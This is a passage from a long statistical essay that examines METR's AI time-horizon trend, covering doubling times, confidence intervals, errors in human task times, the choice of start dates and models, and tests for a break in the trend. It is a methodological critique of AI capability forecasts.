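The dates move by less than eight months, which the post treats as a sign that the forecast is robust. They come from fitting a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date, to the models before Opus 4.5. With GPT-2 and GPT-3 excluded, a statistical comparison that penalises extra parameters gave the hyperbola 99% of the support against an exponential. But with the 50% baseline, Opus 4.5 scored slightly lower than the model before it, which is hard to reconcile with a curve about to rise sharply. Projecting the AIs' slopes directly, instead of the crossing points, gave a date around 2029.

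A commenter objected that the ratio of 50% to 80% horizons, which depends on the slope, had shown no consistent trend before Opus 4.5. The post's author replied that the slopes of OpenAI's models had flattened significantly, but conceded that the trend across all companies became significant only with Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 was also slightly less reliable than its predecessors on short tasks, which exposes a flaw in the measure. A model can gain a very long horizon by getting worse at easy tasks, because a flatter curve looks more like the human one.

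With a fixed success rate, the slope is much less sensitive to the human data. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raised METR's horizons by 28% to 47%, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's stronger testers tended to get the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this. The help that testers receive also affects the level. METR let people use language models on some of its tasks, which shortens the human times and so lowers the AIs' horizons. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies the method to another machine-learning benchmark, instead assumes a typical AI researcher working without AI.

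### Tasks that need judgment

Almost all of these lines are based on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Developers can train models on such tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, so progress on them may be unusually fast. For its November 2026 update, METR added tasks without a clear right answer, and Newsroom America describes two of them.

In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs but considered none of them useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 still reached a rating of "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already included a set of rated conceptual arguments among the five tasks it used to test Opus 5.5 in September (METR, 2026).

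These results show a gap in level and some improvement over the year, but they do not give a slope, because two verbal ratings are not enough to compute a doubling time. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, adds that METR has few judgment tasks. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

The evidence of rapid gains still comes from tasks whose results can be checked. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", largely because of its results in a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. A forecaster who applies METR's doubling time to all AI research has to assume that judgment improves at the same rate, but no one has measured how fast judgment improves.

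### Work inside OpenAI and Google

Company records cover a different sample, the tasks that researchers give to AI agents. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* reported success rates for these tasks, grouped by how long a person would have needed. An AI classifier estimated the times and judged the outcomes, and OpenAI excluded sessions with uncertain results. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

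OpenAI continued the series in November with a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main figures. The figures for two-to-four-hour tasks count only successes without human intervention.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
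| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula gives a rough horizon from these four numbers if every task is assigned the midpoint of its group on a logarithmic scale. The 50% horizon grows from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling every five months, which is within the range of METR's own estimates. The 80% horizon grows only from about 13 minutes to 16, doubling every 19 months. Both 80% horizons are far below the task lengths in the table, so small errors in the percentages would change them a great deal. Still, the same records can produce a steep line or a nearly flat one, depending on the success rate chosen.

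Naam, an author and investor, chose 80% for the comparison he published in November 2026. He estimated what METR's trend implied for the models used inside OpenAI and Google by converting their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons. These were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were 111 and 114 times as long as the internal ones. Naam also reconstructed a horizon of 26.7 hours for the most capable models available on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These last ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, though Faisal quotes an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI. The gap is about four times larger when the comparison uses the best models available instead of the models each company used.

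A gap like this doesn't necessarily change the slope. If the internal horizon were always 33 times shorter but doubled at the same rate, it would trail the extrapolated one by five doublings, or about 18 months at METR's latest pace of doubling every 3.6 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Faisal reports that the gap has roughly tripled since June. But at METR's latest pace, a horizon grows only about 2.2-fold in four months, so the gap could have tripled in that time only if the extrapolated line were steeper than METR's or the internal horizon had shrunk.

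Any slope drawn from these records depends partly on the mix of tasks. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's researchers changed what they delegated, so better choices may explain part of the rise in success. The slope can also understate the models' improvement if people respond to better models by handing over harder work of the same estimated length.

One of three objections Naam answers in an addendum is that the Epoch index may be a poor basis for estimating horizons. A rough check without the index still leaves a large gap. According to Faisal, METR's update found that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the 80% horizon is 5 to 14 times shorter, as it was for earlier models, the 80% horizon is roughly 3 to 8 hours, more than ten times the companies' figures.

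Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam's comparison cannot settle this because Anthropic has not published comparable data. Anthropic's lead would have to be about a year and a half, at METR's latest pace, to close a 33-fold gap by itself. The Rundown AI cites an Anthropic estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. In that estimate, "led" means that Claude did most of a task under human supervision, so the percentage cannot be converted into a time horizon.

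The objection about impossible tasks could matter much more. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could deliver, while METR's suite consists mostly of tasks that people have completed. Suppose that 18% of delegated tasks are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent must then succeed on nearly 98% of the possible ones, which means odds of 40 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. With the β of 0.66 implied by OpenAI's October figures, this shortens the 80% horizon about 32-fold, which is almost the whole gap that Naam found for OpenAI. With a β of 1, the reduction is tenfold. At 50% success, the same impossible tasks would shorten the horizon by less than half, so a comparison at that level would depend more on the models' abilities and less on which tasks people give them.

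## How much measurement error a logarithmic plot hides

METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom. For Opus 4.6, the estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. On the logarithmic plot, these intervals appear as short vertical bars beside a long, steep line.

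On a chart 10 centimetres tall with a logarithmic axis from one second to 100 hours, the interval for Opus 4.6 takes up 2 centimetres. On a linear axis from zero to 100 hours, it would take up 6. The part of the interval above the estimate is eight times as long as the part below it in hours, but only about twice as long on the logarithmic axis.

This is a sensible way to draw the errors, since METR is more likely to be wrong by some factor than by a fixed number of hours. But readers have to convert the length of the bar into time to see how much progress it covers. The interval for Opus 4.5 spans a factor of 11, or about 3.5 doublings. At 196 days per doubling, METR's figure for the trend since 2019, that is nearly two years of progress.

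METR calculates the intervals by resampling its own data. It draws task families, tasks and attempts at random, refits the curve, and repeats this thousands of times. The intervals show how far the horizon would move with a different draw of similar tasks, but do not account for errors in the human times or in the choice of curve. In METR's January 2026 note on the limits of the method, one of the original paper's main authors reports having no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon. Even so, the author sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

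### What a high R² shows

The straight line on METR's original plot has an R² of about 0.98. R² is the share of the variation in a quantity that a fitted line accounts for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here y_i is the logarithm of a model's horizon, ŷ_i is the height of the line at that model's release date, and ȳ is the average of the y_i. The denominator is larger when the series rises more. From GPT-2 to o3 the horizon doubled nearly 12 times, so the line can miss individual models by a wide margin before R² falls much. If the points are spread evenly over that range, an R² of 0.98 corresponds to a typical miss of about 40%. The same misses over a period with three doublings would give an R² of about 0.77.

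A high R² is also poor evidence that the growth rate is constant. Take a series with no measurement error at all, whose growth rate changes steadily until it is r times what it was at the start. For evenly spaced observations, the best straight line through the logarithms has

$$R^2 = \frac{15(r+1)^2}{15(r+1)^2 + (r-1)^2}$$

| Growth rate at the end, compared with the start | R² of the best straight line |
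|---|---|
| The same | 1.000 |
| Twice, or half | 0.993 |
| Three times, or one third | 0.984 |
| Zero (growth has stopped) | 0.938 |

A forecaster could therefore get an R² of 0.98 from a series whose growth rate had tripled or fallen by two thirds. METR's choice of models also raises R². It fits the trend to models that were at the frontier when they came out, so the series almost has to rise, and almost any steadily rising series has a high R² against time.

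### How people read logarithmic charts

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers tested how well the general public understood the logarithmic charts they were being shown. In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (2020), Romano, Sotis and colleagues showed Americans the same death counts on either a linear or a logarithmic axis. About 84% of those with the linear chart answered a basic question about it correctly, compared with about 41% of those with the logarithmic one. The effect on opinions is less clear. In a similar Canadian experiment that year, Sevi and colleagues found that the scale made no difference to support for confinement measures.

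People who follow AI forecasts may be better at this than the average respondent, but they face the same kind of problem when they read METR's plot. Under TH1.1, METR gave an early version of GPT-4 an interval of 1.6 to 6.9 minutes, and Opus 4.5 one of 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. The top of each interval is 4.3 times the bottom, so the two bars are equally long on the page, even though the first covers about 5 minutes and the second more than 9 hours.

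### Too few long tasks

The leading models of 2025 had horizons of between one and four hours, but METR's suite then contained only 14 tasks in that range, according to *How to game the METR plot*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. Its failure on all six tasks of two to four hours pulled the fitted curve down. Most of those six came from cybersecurity contests, and the post suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training its models in that skill. If so, the estimate depended more on the subject of those six tasks than on their length.

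METR's curve also uses the other tasks, which narrows the interval, but only if the logistic shape is right. The commenter whose local regression assumed no such shape got somewhat wider intervals. In the same thread, one of the original paper's authors disputed parts of the post but named the limited number and range of tasks among the main reasons people overrate the measure.

Measurement error grows as a model's horizon approaches the length of the longest tasks in the suite. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks. TH1.1 has no tasks over 30 hours, so when a model passes most of the long ones, the data show that its horizon is long but not how long. The upper limit of 66 hours for Opus 4.6 is more than twice the length of the longest task. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable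 with this suite.

Including more long tasks helps reduce the uncertainty. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon under TH1 to 2.3 times under TH1.1, which has about twice as many tasks of eight hours or more. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues also adds longer tasks, though its title says that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

A few tasks can still greatly change the estimate for a leading model. About 15% of the tasks in TH1.1 are public, and METR recalculated the horizons without them in its March 2026 note on modelling choices. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from removing RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research problems. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in anywhere from none to half of its attempts,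 while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks showed no sign that the model had memorised them. METR's best guess is that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation problems and that these five problems strongly affect its estimate.

In *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer, Nathan Witkin considers leaked tasks a wider problem. He could identify 35 of the task families that METR took from HCAST, the collection that supplies most of its tasks longer than a minute, and the problems or their solutions were public in 21 of them. METR's recalculation suggests that this matters little for most models, but it doesn't fully answer Witkin, because METR classes only 28 of its 157 HCAST tasks as public, a much smaller share than his.

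### Errors in the human times

The values on the vertical axis depend on how long people took to complete the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR had no usable human time for 29% of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 and relied on an expert's estimate instead. These gaps are concentrated among the longest tasks, which matter most for forecasts. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, people completed only 5 under timed conditions.

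METR's March note estimates how noisy the times are by comparing testers who completed the same task, and by comparing expert estimates with the times testers later achieved. About 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of 4. Averaging the times of three successful testers reduces the margin to a factor of about 1.8. Some individual errors are obvious. For example, *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data list the easy version of a task the contributor designed at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

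With random noise of this kind, the tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely than others to have times that are too high, so METR probably overstates the length of its longest tasks and therefore the horizons of the best models. To estimate by how much, METR added noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated the relationship back to zero noise. The correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but it is very uncertain. When METR added as much noise as it thinks the data already contain, the effect ranged from nothing to an increase of 150%.

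Witkin's main complaint is about the testers. HCAST recruited 140 engineers, mostly through METR employees' professional networks, and METR's original suite used 286 successful attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, roughly three per task. The engineers earned $50 to $100 an hour, so slow work paid more, and only the fastest person on each task received the bonus for speed. They also lacked background knowledge. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Kwa and colleagues report that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as staff on METR's own code.

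Witkin concludes that the contractors' times are too long, which makes the horizons too high. METR agrees that the error is in that direction, because its contractors were new to the tasks. How much the error matters depends on how the horizon is used. An employer comparing an AI with an experienced member of staff should discount the horizon heavily. The contractors' times are right for a comparison with a newly hired contractor, and the AIs' results on METR's internal code matched what those times would predict.

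### Choices in the analysis

METR has also made mistakes in the calculation. Until March 2026 its software included a penalty that made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, including that of Opus 4.6, which was first published as 14.5 hours. The March note also reports other defensible analyses, most of which gave even lower figures.

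| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected figure | 11 h 59 min |
| One slope for all models, adjusted for noise in human times | 7 h 51 min |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| One slope for all models, private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 36 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

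These figures are all within the published interval, though the last is at its lower end. METR's headline number is near the top of the reasonable estimates, so a line started from it gives an earlier date than most of the alternatives would. METR still considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction.

Even the software used to run the models affects the measured time horizon. When METR moved the same tasks to a new testing platform, GPT-4o's horizon fell by about a third and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose by about a third, though much of this is probably chance variation between runs.

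### Why the slope is more certain than the level

METR defends the forecast by arguing that it depends mainly on the line's slope, which errors in level do not change. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too high by that factor, so the line moves up but its slope stays the same. Kwa and colleagues estimated the doubling time at 207 days with a 95% interval of 166 to 240, a margin of about 19%, although the horizons of individual models were uncertain by a factor of about two.

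The most direct test came from ErnestScribbler in November 2026. METR treats each human time as exact. ErnestScribbler allowed for failed attempts, averages based on very few people, and tasks that nobody had completed, and carried that uncertainty through to the horizons and the trend. The intervals around the horizons widened by only 14%. A model's horizon depends on many tasks, so independent errors largely average out, even though the proper interval for a single task's human time is "enormous", as Witkin had argued. Errors shared by all the tasks would not average out. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as individual testers typically differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

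The effect on a forecast is easy to calculate. If all horizons are wrong by a factor k and the doubling time is T, the predicted date moves by

$$\Delta = T \log_2 k$$

With METR's doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, a 2.3-fold error in the measured time horizon moves the forecast date by 157 days. An 18-fold error, the largest gap between the contractors and METR's own engineers, moves it by about 18 months. These shifts are the same however far ahead the target is, whereas an error in the doubling time moves the date further with every doubling. The next table starts from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon and compares a 2.3-fold error in the horizon with a doubling time of 161 days, the upper end of METR's interval.

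| Target horizon | Doublings needed | Time at 131 days per doubling | Shift from 2.3-fold level error | Delay if doubling takes 161 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.8 | 498 days | 157 days | 114 days |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | 967 days | 157 days | 221 days |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 10.7 | 1,402 days | 157 days | 321 days |

For month-long tasks, the level is the larger worry. Beyond about five doublings the slope matters more.

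This defence works well against errors in the human times but less well against the choice of tasks. When METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, a larger change than any in ErnestScribbler's check. The line became steeper because the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR notes that the new doubling time lies within the old interval, but this is limited reassurance because the interval describes what would happen with an entirely new set of tasks, and most of TH1.1's tasks came from TH1.

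### Errors that would change the slope

An error tilts the line if it affects long tasks differently from short ones. Suppose another group of people would match METR's times on short tasks but would be k times as fast on tasks R times as long, with the gap widening evenly on a logarithmic scale in between. Measured by their times, the doubling time would be

$$T' = \frac{T}{1 - \log k / \log R}$$

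ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger testers worked on the harder tasks, which would cause one such error. If METR gave its longest tasks to its best people, average testers would have needed longer, and recent models' horizons are too low relative to older ones. Suppose average testers would take twice as long on the longest tasks, so k is one half, and that the tasks span a factor of 10,000. The doubling time would then fall from 131 days to 122, so progress would have been slightly faster than METR reports. METR's January note argues similarly that the wide range of task lengths limits how much such errors affect the slope. The effect is larger for the recent trend, because horizons grew only about 200-fold from early GPT-4 to Opus 4.6. Over that range, the same twofold error shortens the doubling time by about 12%.

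Witkin expects an error in the opposite direction. He argues that specialists would save little time on very short tasks but much more on long ones, which would compress the range of task lengths and lengthen the doubling time. If specialists were no faster on one-minute tasks and ten times as fast on eight-hour ones, the doubling time would rise from 131 days to about 209. That would be a serious correction, but it requires specialists' advantage to grow steeply with task length, and Witkin offers no measurements of this. Correcting for one of his own examples, time spent reading instructions, would make the line steeper, because that time inflates short tasks most and removing it would lower the horizons of older models.

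Errors in human times have distorted the slope in at least one documented case. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for which engineers had estimated the times instead of measuring them. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. The estimates assumed engineers who already knew the code, and they understated how long contractors needed, especially for the easiest problems. That made the weaker models' estimated horizons too short and the estimated growth too fast.

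Noise in the long tasks has a similar but smaller effect, because METR's correction for it barely changes the estimates for models before Opus 4.5. On a line drawn from early GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (12 hours), the time horizon doubles every 138 days. Lowering Opus 4.6 to the corrected 7 hours 38 minutes lengthens the doubling time to 151 days.

Messier tasks seem to lower the trend line more than they change its slope. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work harder, such as limited resources and changing surroundings. Witkin stresses that no model passed more than 30% of the messier half. But performance on that half improved about as fast as on the cleaner half, with no sign of a plateau.

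None of these checks can settle a concern raised by Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR. The times for most of the longest tasks are estimates, and if the estimators shared a tendency to guess too high or too low, METR could have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025.

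## How the start date and the choice of models change the forecast

Starting the fit in 2024 instead of 2019 cuts METR's doubling time roughly in half, while errors in the human task-completion times changed it by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. Anyone who extends the line has to decide which years and models to include, and METR's publications support several choices.

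| Models included | Tasks | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | TH1, first release | about 7 months | 166–240 days |
| 2019 to late 2025 | TH1 | 196 days | 162–223 days |
| 2019 to late 2025 | TH1.1, with TH1 for the oldest models | 196 days | – |
| Since 2023 | TH1 | 165 days | 129–211 days |
| Since 2023 | TH1.1 | 131 days | 107–161 days |
| Since 2024 | TH1 | 109 days | – |
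| Since 2024 | TH1.1 | 89 days | – |
| Latest pace, November 2026 | updated suite | about 3.6 months (110 days) | – |

The six middle rows come from METR's January 2026 release. An interval would be most useful for the fits since 2024, which use the fewest models, but METR gave none for them. METR also made these fits before it corrected its software in March 2026. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, so the doubling times for the recent windows are probably a little too short.

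### One forecast with four doubling times

Claude Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025 with a horizon of about five hours. The end of 2028 is about 1,130 days later, so a line with doubling time T, in days, gives a horizon in hours of

$$h = 5 \times 2^{1130/T}$$

| Doubling time | Doublings by the end of 2028 | Horizon | In working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 5.8 | 270 hours | 7 weeks |
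| 131 days | 8.6 | 2,000 hours | 1 year |
| 110 days | 10.3 | 6,200 hours | 3 years |
| 89 days | 12.7 | 33,000 hours | 17 years |

The horizons differ by a factor of more than 100, although every row starts from the same model and uses a doubling time that METR published. The doubling time is in the exponent, so a small change in it has a large effect on the forecast. Lengthening a 131-day doubling time by 1% lowers the forecast by about 6%.

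The forecast ranges from METR's two intervals do not overlap. The interval for 2019 to 2025 gives between 170 and 630 hours at the end of 2028, and the TH1.1 interval for models since 2023 gives between 650 and 7,500 hours. Each interval covers the uncertainty in the slope for one window but leaves out the uncertainty about which window to use.

Researchers who use the trend as an input often use a range of doubling times instead of a single estimate. Tadepalli (2026) assumes a doubling time of four to seven months in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which models the economics of whether AI research could speed itself up. That range alone produces a 16-fold spread in horizons by the end of 2028.

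A trend estimated from a short window can also change within a few months. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 so far, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that very fast progress in 2025 might produce an eight-hour horizon by August, but concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. By January 2026, with the models of late 2025 included, METR's fit to data from 2024 onward gave a doubling time of 109 days on the same task suite and 89 on the new one.

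### Finding a break

Choosing 2024 as the start date amounts to claiming that the trend broke around then. The usual test fits a line that may change slope once:

$$\log h = a + bt + c\,\max(0,\, t - t_b)$$

The broken-line model has slope b before the date t_b and b + c after it. A computer tries many values of t_b and keeps the one with the smallest residual sum of squares (RSS). The main alternative is a quadratic, log h = a + bt + ct², whose slope changes by the same amount every year. The two models can fit past data about equally well and still give very different forecasts, because the broken line continues at its latest slope while the quadratic keeps getting steeper.

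Extra parameters never make the best fit worse, so a comparison has to charge for them. The most common charge is the Akaike information criterion,

$$\text{AIC} = n\ln\frac{\text{RSS}}{n} + 2k$$

where n is the number of models, k is the number of fitted parameters, and a lower value is better. One analyst compared all three curves on METR's series, keeping only models that set a new record when they came out. The search put the break in March 2024 for 50% horizons and in April 2024 for 80% horizons. In both cases the broken line had the lowest AIC, ahead of the quadratic and the straight line.

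This is weaker evidence than it looks, because TH1.1 has only 11 models that were at the frontier on release. With that few points, the broken line scores better than the straight one on AIC if it lowers the total squared error by at least 30%. On AICc, the version statisticians recommend for small samples, the reduction must be at least 68%.

Searching for the break date also raises the chance of finding a break where none exists. If that chance is 5% for a single date chosen in advance, it rises to about 40% for at least one false break across ten independent tests. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%. People who have already seen the plot also choose which kind of break to look for. For example, one reader of the analysis asked for a test of a slowdown after o3.

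The best protection against choosing a break in the trend to fit the data is to state the break before new data arrive, and something close to this happened. Kwa and colleagues wrote in their original paper that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, though they had only six models as evidence. The best of those was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, whose time horizon METR later estimated at 60 minutes on TH1.1. Opus 4.5, released nine months later, reached 320 minutes, also on TH1.1. That is a doubling every 113 days, within the range they had suggested. Two estimates with wide intervals are not enough to establish a slope, but the 2024 break was proposed before Opus 4.5 was released, so it could not have been chosen to fit that result.

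This later growth, from 60 to 320 minutes, is also evidence that the apparent break in 2024 reflects a real change in the pace of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found a nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, which the best models crossed between 2023 and early 2025. Crossing it could have produced an apparent break without any change in pace, but the later growth was just as fast and took place entirely above that stretch.

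### How well other data agree on the date

Growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which does not use human task times, also sped up. Epoch AI finds that the best score grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before, with a 90% acceleration in April 2024. In METR's horizons, it finds a smaller acceleration of 40%, in October 2024. In the search described above, the break in the same METR series came seven months earlier. The evidence for some acceleration in 2024 is therefore good, but estimates of its size and exact date differ widely.

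Epoch AI has also compared curves by cross-validation, hiding some of the models, fitting each curve to the rest, and checking how well it predicts the hidden ones. A curve that fits noise does badly on this test, so there is no need for a separate penalty for extra parameters. Across four measures of capability, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the data best. The reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves that bend upward did nearly as well on individual measures, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

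Under this description, a forecaster has to decide which of the two groups' trends future models will follow. In Epoch AI's data, the best non-reasoning model rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 135.8 in February 2025, or about 9 points a year. The best model of any kind reached 154 in November 2025, or about 17 points a year from the same starting point. The cause of the break matters for this choice, and the later discussion of computing power includes the spending behind reasoning models.

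Epoch AI calculates its index by fitting all models and benchmarks jointly. Its *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that new results can therefore slightly change the scores of old models. This means the size of a past break in the trend can change even if no one retests the models before and after it.

### Short series and random walks

An ordinary regression treats each model's distance from the line as independent of the others, so after one model lands above the line, the next is as likely to land below it as above. Technologies may not behave this way, because each product builds on the one before it. In that case, an unexpected advance raises everything that follows, and a run of good luck looks the same as a steeper trend.

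J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond developed the statistics of this second case in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016). They studied unit costs, which fall exponentially for many technologies, and modelled the logarithm of the cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \mu + n_t$$

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and n_t is a random shock with standard deviation σ. The same equation works for a quantity that grows.

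A forecaster who has seen m yearly changes estimates the drift by their average, which depends only on the first and last values of y. A forecast τ years ahead then goes wrong in two ways. The shocks still to come add up to a variance of τσ². The estimate of the drift has a variance of σ²/m, and projecting it over τ years multiplies the error by τ, which adds τ²σ²/m. Together,

$$\text{variance of the forecast error} = \sigma^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

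For distant dates, the second term dominates unless the record is long. Suppose the time horizon's yearly growth typically differs from its average by one doubling (σ = 1, an illustrative value). One standard error then corresponds to the following factors.

| Years ahead | Growth estimated from 2 years | Growth estimated from 7 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 3 | 6.7-fold | 4.2-fold |
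| 5 | 18-fold | 7.6-fold |

Farmer and Lafond collected cost data on 66 technologies, including chemicals, transistors and solar panels, and tested the formula with hindcasts on the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. At each point in a series, they estimated the drift from only five yearly changes, forecast the following years and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. The errors grew roughly as the theory predicts the further ahead they forecast, and once scaled by each technology's volatility, the errors for very different technologies followed the same distribution. The simplest version of the formula understated the errors because an unusually good year tended to carry over into the next, so they added a term for that correlation.

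Their sample favours trends that continued, because the hindcasts excluded the 13 technologies whose costs did not clearly fall, and people rarely keep decades of records on technologies that failed. Measurements of AI time horizons also have a large error that this formula leaves out. Applied fairly to METR's series, the formula would probably give an even wider range of forecasts.

The formula also helps with the choice between a long window and a short one. A long window averages out more shocks, but if growth has changed, it includes years that no longer apply. In a random walk, two years of data beat seven if the current drift differs from the seven-year average by more than

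$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{7}} \approx 0.6\,\sigma$$

A doubling time of 196 days is 1.9 doublings a year, and one of 89 days is 4.1, a gap of 2.2 doublings a year. If σ is one doubling, the gap is nearly four times the threshold for favouring the recent window. Some of the gap is noise, and the analyst picked the start date after seeing the data, but even half the gap would favour the recent window. If σ were three doublings, the gap would be only slightly above the threshold, and the case for discarding the older data would be weak.

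### Which models go on the line

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, projected METR's 80% horizons to 2030. They chose the models by searching METR's data for names containing "gpt", which selected 10 of the 32. Those 10 include several versions of GPT-4 and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but not OpenAI's o3 or any Claude model.

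The rule is arbitrary, but it barely changed the slope. The ten models gave a doubling time of about seven months, and all 32 gave 6.8 months, with a 95% interval of 6.0 to 7.8. Both sets include GPT-2, and in a least-squares fit a point's influence on the slope is proportional to its distance from the average date. If the average release date is early 2024, GPT-2 has ten times as much influence as a model released six months from the average. This also explains why METR's two estimates for 2019 to 2025 give the same doubling time to the day. METR never ran GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on TH1.1, so both fits use the same early points, and their agreement adds little evidence that the long-run slope is right.

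The start date affected this projection much more than the search for "gpt" did. O'Neill and colleagues write that by 2030 AI will be about 200 times "more capable" than GPT-5, meaning that its 80% horizon will be 200 times as long. If the horizon instead doubled every 131 days, METR's figure for 50% horizons since 2023, it would become roughly 5,000 times as long over the same period.

O'Neill and colleagues selected the series as well as the models for their chart of exponential growth in AI. They fitted 298 series, kept the 158 with a positive growth rate, an R² of at least 0.5 and a reasonably narrow interval, and showed 12 of those. This is a fair way to estimate doubling times for things that do grow exponentially, but the chart cannot show how common such growth is, because the filter removed series that shrank, stalled or fluctuated widely. Some of the remaining series are very short.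 The fastest, the size of the smallest model that passes a certain benchmark, halves every 3.3 months, based on five points. Private investment in robotics doubles every 9.5 months, based on seven points, with an interval from 6.1 to 21.9 months.

METR's own rule, which admits only frontier models, is more defensible. In TH1, 17 of 33 models qualified. But luck in measurement can turn a model into a record-holder. On TH1, GPT-4's November 2023 version had a horizon of 8.5 minutes, well above the March version's 5.4 minutes. On TH1.1, the gap almost vanished, with horizons of 3.6 and 3.5 minutes. A model whose score is too high by luck also excludes slightly better successors from the trend line if their scores are less lucky.

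METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models, since it lacks the staff to test every release. In the summer of 2026, the list had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

A line through the best model at each date also mixes companies, so its slope can change even when every company progresses at a constant rate. Suppose one company is at 150 on some index and gains 10 points a year, while another is at 140 and gains 20. The best score rises by 10 points in the first year, when the second company catches up, and by 20 points a year after that.

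### Anthropic's acceleration

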